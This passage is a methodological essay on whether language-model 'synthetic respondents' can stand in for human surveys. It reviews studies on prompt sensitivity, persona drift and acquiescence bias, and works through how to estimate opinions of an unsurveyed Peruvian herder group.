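The first claim needs some care, because people express their values differently in different circumstances. Somebody may support a legal right to euthanasia and oppose it for her own father. Johnson also argues that prompting a model helps to create the values that researchers then measure. But the values in question here are those of Brazilian Catholics, whose opinions don't change when a researcher labels the options with numbers instead of letters, so any change the labels cause in the result is error.

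How weak the evidence is depends on the size of the error. Imagine that true support is either 40% or 60%, that both seem equally likely beforehand, and that the survey reports 60%. If its errors follow a normal distribution around the truth with a standard deviation of s percentage points, this result is

exp(20² / 2s²)

times as probable if true support is 60% as if it is 40%. When s is 5 points, the ratio is about 3,000, which nearly settles the matter. At 10 points it is about 7, and at 20 only about 1.6, which raises the probability of majority support from 50% to 62%.

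### Tests on value questionnaires

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of irrelevant changes in question format with the size of real cultural differences. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the international surveys that Durmus and colleagues had used. They reversed the answer scale, or had the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one study of Nigeria and another of Germany used different formats, the formats alone could create or hide an ordinary national difference. Using the same format for both countries would remove the part of the shift that is common to both.

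In a less direct test, the models rated cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Assigning the models the role of hiring manager, job applicant or career coach also changed their preferences on three, but this may be reasonable, since a manager and an applicant may want different things from a letter.

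Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. When they offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison between 11 countries, and a ranking appeared only when they removed that option. A forced choice can expose a weak leaning that a neutral option hides, or create one where there was none, and a researcher can't tell from the answers alone which has happened.

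Those tests concerned models' default answers, while *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested personas. The researchers had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people, chat briefly about an unrelated subject, such as chess or grammar, and then complete a questionnaire on ten basic values. If Gandalf scores higher than Saruman on benevolence after a chat about chess, he should also score higher after a joke. The researchers measured this consistency by correlating the personas' rankings after different chats.

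The best model scored 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. In studies that followed human participants over time, the same kind of correlation was 0.57 from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 from age 20 to 28. The personas' values therefore changed more, relative to one another, after a short change of subject than the human participants' values did over eight years of early adulthood. Lengthening the chat from 3 messages to 43 lowered the best model's score for the fictional characters from 0.42 to about 0.16, as the personas drifted towards the same set of values. These models date from early 2024 or before. Most surveys don't begin with small talk, but a long series of earlier questions might have a similar effect.

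Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, with paraphrases and translations in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models with at least 34 billion parameters answered fairly consistently across paraphrases, languages, related questions, and multiple-choice and free-text formats. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is a complete reversal, inconsistency across related questions on one topic averaged 0.29 for people, 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.12 for its base version. Like people, Llama 3 was consistent about women's rights and inconsistent about euthanasia.

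The comparison with people favours the models, though, because Moore and colleagues recorded the probability of each option for most models but only a single choice from each person. Someone who switches from "yes" to "no" gets the worst possible score, while a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% gets a much better one. A model that always gave both options 50% would look perfectly consistent, which may be partly why base models did so well. The models were also hard to steer towards particular values. Adding the name of a relevant value, such as "universalism", to a question affected the answer less than adding the names of unrelated values.

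Khan and colleagues mostly changed the format, whereas much of Moore and colleagues' test changed the wording, and that may explain part of the disagreement. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, varied both together with the persona. They combined five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the question's wording, the task instruction and the option labels. In most of their 13 models, the instruction and the labels moved the answers more than either kind of rewording did. They then calculated, for each question,

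artefact share = variation from the four irrelevant features / (variation from those features + variation from the persona)

On many items of a personality test this share was above 50%, so the irrelevant features together affected the answers more than the persona did. This tests the argument's second step almost directly, but only for models with up to 14 billion parameters. The persona texts may also have contained little about personality, which would raise the share even for a good model.

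Larger and newer models do better on some of these tests. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models completed a value questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's two sets of scores correlated at 0.954 or higher, though rewording still had a moderate effect. *GYROval* gave 20 models 224 everyday dilemmas on topics such as obedience and independence. Changes of role, topic, language and temperature could move a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of the models was more consistent than chance would predict. That consistency may partly reflect the fixed order of the two options. The option that raised the score came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where an automatic check could identify it, so a model that prefers second options would appear consistently independent-minded.

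### People's answers move too

Survey researchers can object that people's answers also depend on how they are asked. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, Kalton and Schuman's 1981 review for the Royal Statistical Society, covered the effects of wording, question order, middle options and "don't know". Some of the effects are large. More people will say that something should not be forbidden than will say it should be allowed, though the size of the difference varies a lot between questions. Gallup rejects the idea that a question retrieves a "hard-coded attitude" from memory. If any sensitivity to wording disqualified an answer as evidence of values, it would disqualify most opinion polls.

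So the first step of the argument can require only that irrelevant changes have effects that are small or that researchers can allow for, rather than perfect stability. Decades of experiments have made it easier to allow for such effects in people. For instance, a 1999 estimate by Krosnick, cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts at around 10%, and pollsters can balance their questions accordingly. Nobody has a comparable record for a newly released model, and one model's biases are a poor guide to another's.

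Models' biases can also differ in kind. As Tjuatja and colleagues found, models may react to changes that people ignore. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, showed how much this can matter on personality and risk questionnaires. They write an answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the middle of the scale and θ is the trait. The value of k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for its opposite, "I keep my cool". The bias b is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the statement. On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier with θ = 4 and no bias answers 4 to the first statement and 2 to the second. A respondent with an average trait (θ = 3) and a bias of +1 answers 4 to both. A questionnaire with only the first kind of statement can't distinguish them.

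Meyer and colleagues gave both kinds of statement to 56 instruction-tuned models and compared them with about 21,000 people. People who agreed more with one kind agreed less with the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across five traits. Among the models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. Bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of those between people. The ten commercial models had less bias than the open ones but more than people on some traits. The models answered without personas, so these percentages don't apply directly to differences between synthetic respondents. But they show that a questionnaire that measures traits in people can mostly measure bias in models.

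The strongest reply to the objection is that a person can reconsider her answers, which matters whatever the size of any bias. When she gives contradictory answers about euthanasia, an interviewer can point this out, ask what she meant and let her decide which answer she stands by. Her second answer is new information about her. A model prompted to answer as a Catholic in Brazil will also resolve a contradiction if someone points it out, but its reply is another continuation of the prompt, not the reconsidered view of an actual Brazilian Catholic.

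### The same wrong answer every time

Better models may eventually give stable answers under every prompt, which would remove prompt sensitivity as an objection to synthetic answers but wouldn't make the answers correct. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models placed all countries close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension and far from the countries' real scores. A model could make the same error however a researcher phrased the question.

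In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of models' rankings separately from their agreement with people. They asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority, with a fixed number in each column. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. At temperature zero, Gemini-2.5-Pro's repeated rankings correlated at 0.997, but how it related the statements to one another was essentially uncorrelated with the human pattern (−0.033). GPT-5.1's rankings correlated at only 0.473, but it agreed with people more (0.105).

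The method exaggerates this contrast. Zheng and colleagues inferred how a model relates the statements from differences between its repeated rankings. When the rankings are almost identical, only a little noise remains to analyse, so a very stable model will tend to score badly. Correlating each model's average ranking with the three main viewpoints among the human participants is simpler and avoids this problem. The best correlation in any of the 24 conditions was 0.332 and the median was 0.143, so the models ordered the statements quite differently from these people, whether or not their rankings were stable.

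High reliability can result from bias. If agreement with every statement on a questionnaire is scored in the same direction, a model that tends to choose high numbers will agree with all of them, and its answers will appear to reflect a consistent trait when measured with the usual statistics. According to *GYROval*'s summary of Meyer and colleagues' results, Cronbach's alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96 on such questionnaires but about zero or below on balanced ones.

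### A group nobody has surveyed

For most groups, a researcher can detect a stable error by comparing the synthetic answers with a human survey. But suppose no survey has asked Quechua-speaking herders in the Peruvian highlands whether a doctor should tell a patient's family about a fatal illness before telling the patient. If a model with suitable personas estimates that 70% of them would say yes, the researcher has no human answers to compare with that estimate.

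The researcher can first repeat the survey with different wordings, layouts and models. If the results range from 30% to 80%, she should discard the estimate. If they stay between 66% and 74%, the models agree, but perhaps because they all learned the same outsiders' picture of close-knit rural families.

She can then run the same prompts for groups whose answers she knows, such as Spanish-speaking farmers in Peru and Bolivia. Say that she finds ten such groups, that the model's estimates are 6 points too high on average, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The corrected estimate for the herders is 64%. The 95% prediction interval for one more group of the same kind is

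64 ± 2.26 × 8 × √(1 + 1/10)

or 45% to 83%, so even a majority is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that the model represents the herders as well as it represents the other ten groups. This is doubtful, since a group that nobody has surveyed has probably also written little of the text that models learn from.

The researcher could also use the ten groups' real answers to estimate the herders' answers without a model, by assuming that the herders answer like their neighbours. Khan and colleagues prompted models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from each other. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimised using human answers. Comparing a model's whole-number answers with national averages probably accounts for some of the gap, but could hardly explain a sixfold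 difference. The researcher should therefore check whether the model beats the estimate from neighbours. In Wang's test on European countries, the neighbours' average came much closer to the real answers than the model did.

A model's good results on other questions wouldn't be much reassurance. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using only a few of Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, then compared the result with a grouping based on all six. With very few dimensions, the agreement was close to chance, both for real national scores and for models. A model could therefore be right about the herders' trust in doctors but wrong about whom they think a doctor should tell first.

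Finally, she can show the answers to an anthropologist, a nurse at the local clinic and some of the herders. They may notice that the question ignores godparents, or that the answer depends on who will pay for treatment. They are much less likely to know whether the true figure is 70% or 45%. An outside expert may also share the model's stereotype, so their agreement would add little. The herders are better reviewers, but if she can reach them for a review, she can also ask them the question. A random sample of 35 would give a margin of error of at most about 17 points, which is slightly narrower than the model's interval and doesn't depend on that interval's doubtful assumption.

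An estimate could pass all these checks and still be wrong about the herders, because none of the checks includes a representative set of their answers. The checks also would not reveal a recent change of opinion, like the fall in Trump's approval that Pew's twins missed. In *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter Silver Bulletin, the forecaster Nate Silver warns that a model would miss such a shift among young Black men who voted for Trump.

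### Forecast or measurement

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes measuring something that exists from forecasting an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A forecaster can predict an election from economic growth and the president's approval rating without talking to voters. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and says the academic disagreement is about measurement and interpretation. Work cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) supports the claim about prediction, since simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did.

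Ordinary polls are also open to criticism. Recht doubts that anyone has a satisfactory account of what measuring public opinion means, and pollsters use models to adjust their samples. But a poll collects new information from people, whereas a synthetic survey derives its results from existing information. Ben Warner, co-founder of the synthetic-survey company Electric Twin, accepts much of this in the Silver Bulletin article. He compares the two methods to different tools, and doubts that other data would predict someone's vote better than asking that person.

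*Probable but Not Valid* treats synthetic answers as forecasts and scores them with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. One common example, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If 70% of a group would say yes, a forecast of 70% for each member has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 100% scores 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The rule therefore penalises a model that gives everyone the majority's answer. The paper also compares the forecasts with how often other respondents gave each answer, a baseline that requires no information about the individual.

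On this view, a company could use synthetic answers to decide which of twenty messages to test on real customers, because the test will show how good the forecast was. A research team could fill gaps in a survey by inferring new answers from the ones participants have already given, which Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl propose as an alternative to replacing participants. The estimate for the herders could help decide whether to send interviewers, as long as it is presented with its wide interval. Nobody could report it as what the herders think, and checking its accuracy would require surveying them.

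Even a very accurate forecast of people's answers would not satisfy everyone. James Bisbee, one of the researchers who found that ChatGPT's survey answers changed within months, told Mother Jones in March 2026 that there is "something first-order wrong" with studying humans through a simulated human. When researchers forecast the herders' answer, the herders have no chance to reject the question.

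Exploratory use requires less of the model because nobody relies on its percentages. A researcher might use synthetic respondents to find ambiguous questions, or to collect objections that a committee hasn't considered, as Fulay and Roy did with their student assembly. Prompt sensitivity does little harm here and may even help, since a different wording can produce a different objection, and the committee can judge each one on its merits. But the committee could still mistake an outsider's list of objections for the herders' own and decide that it no longer needs to visit them.
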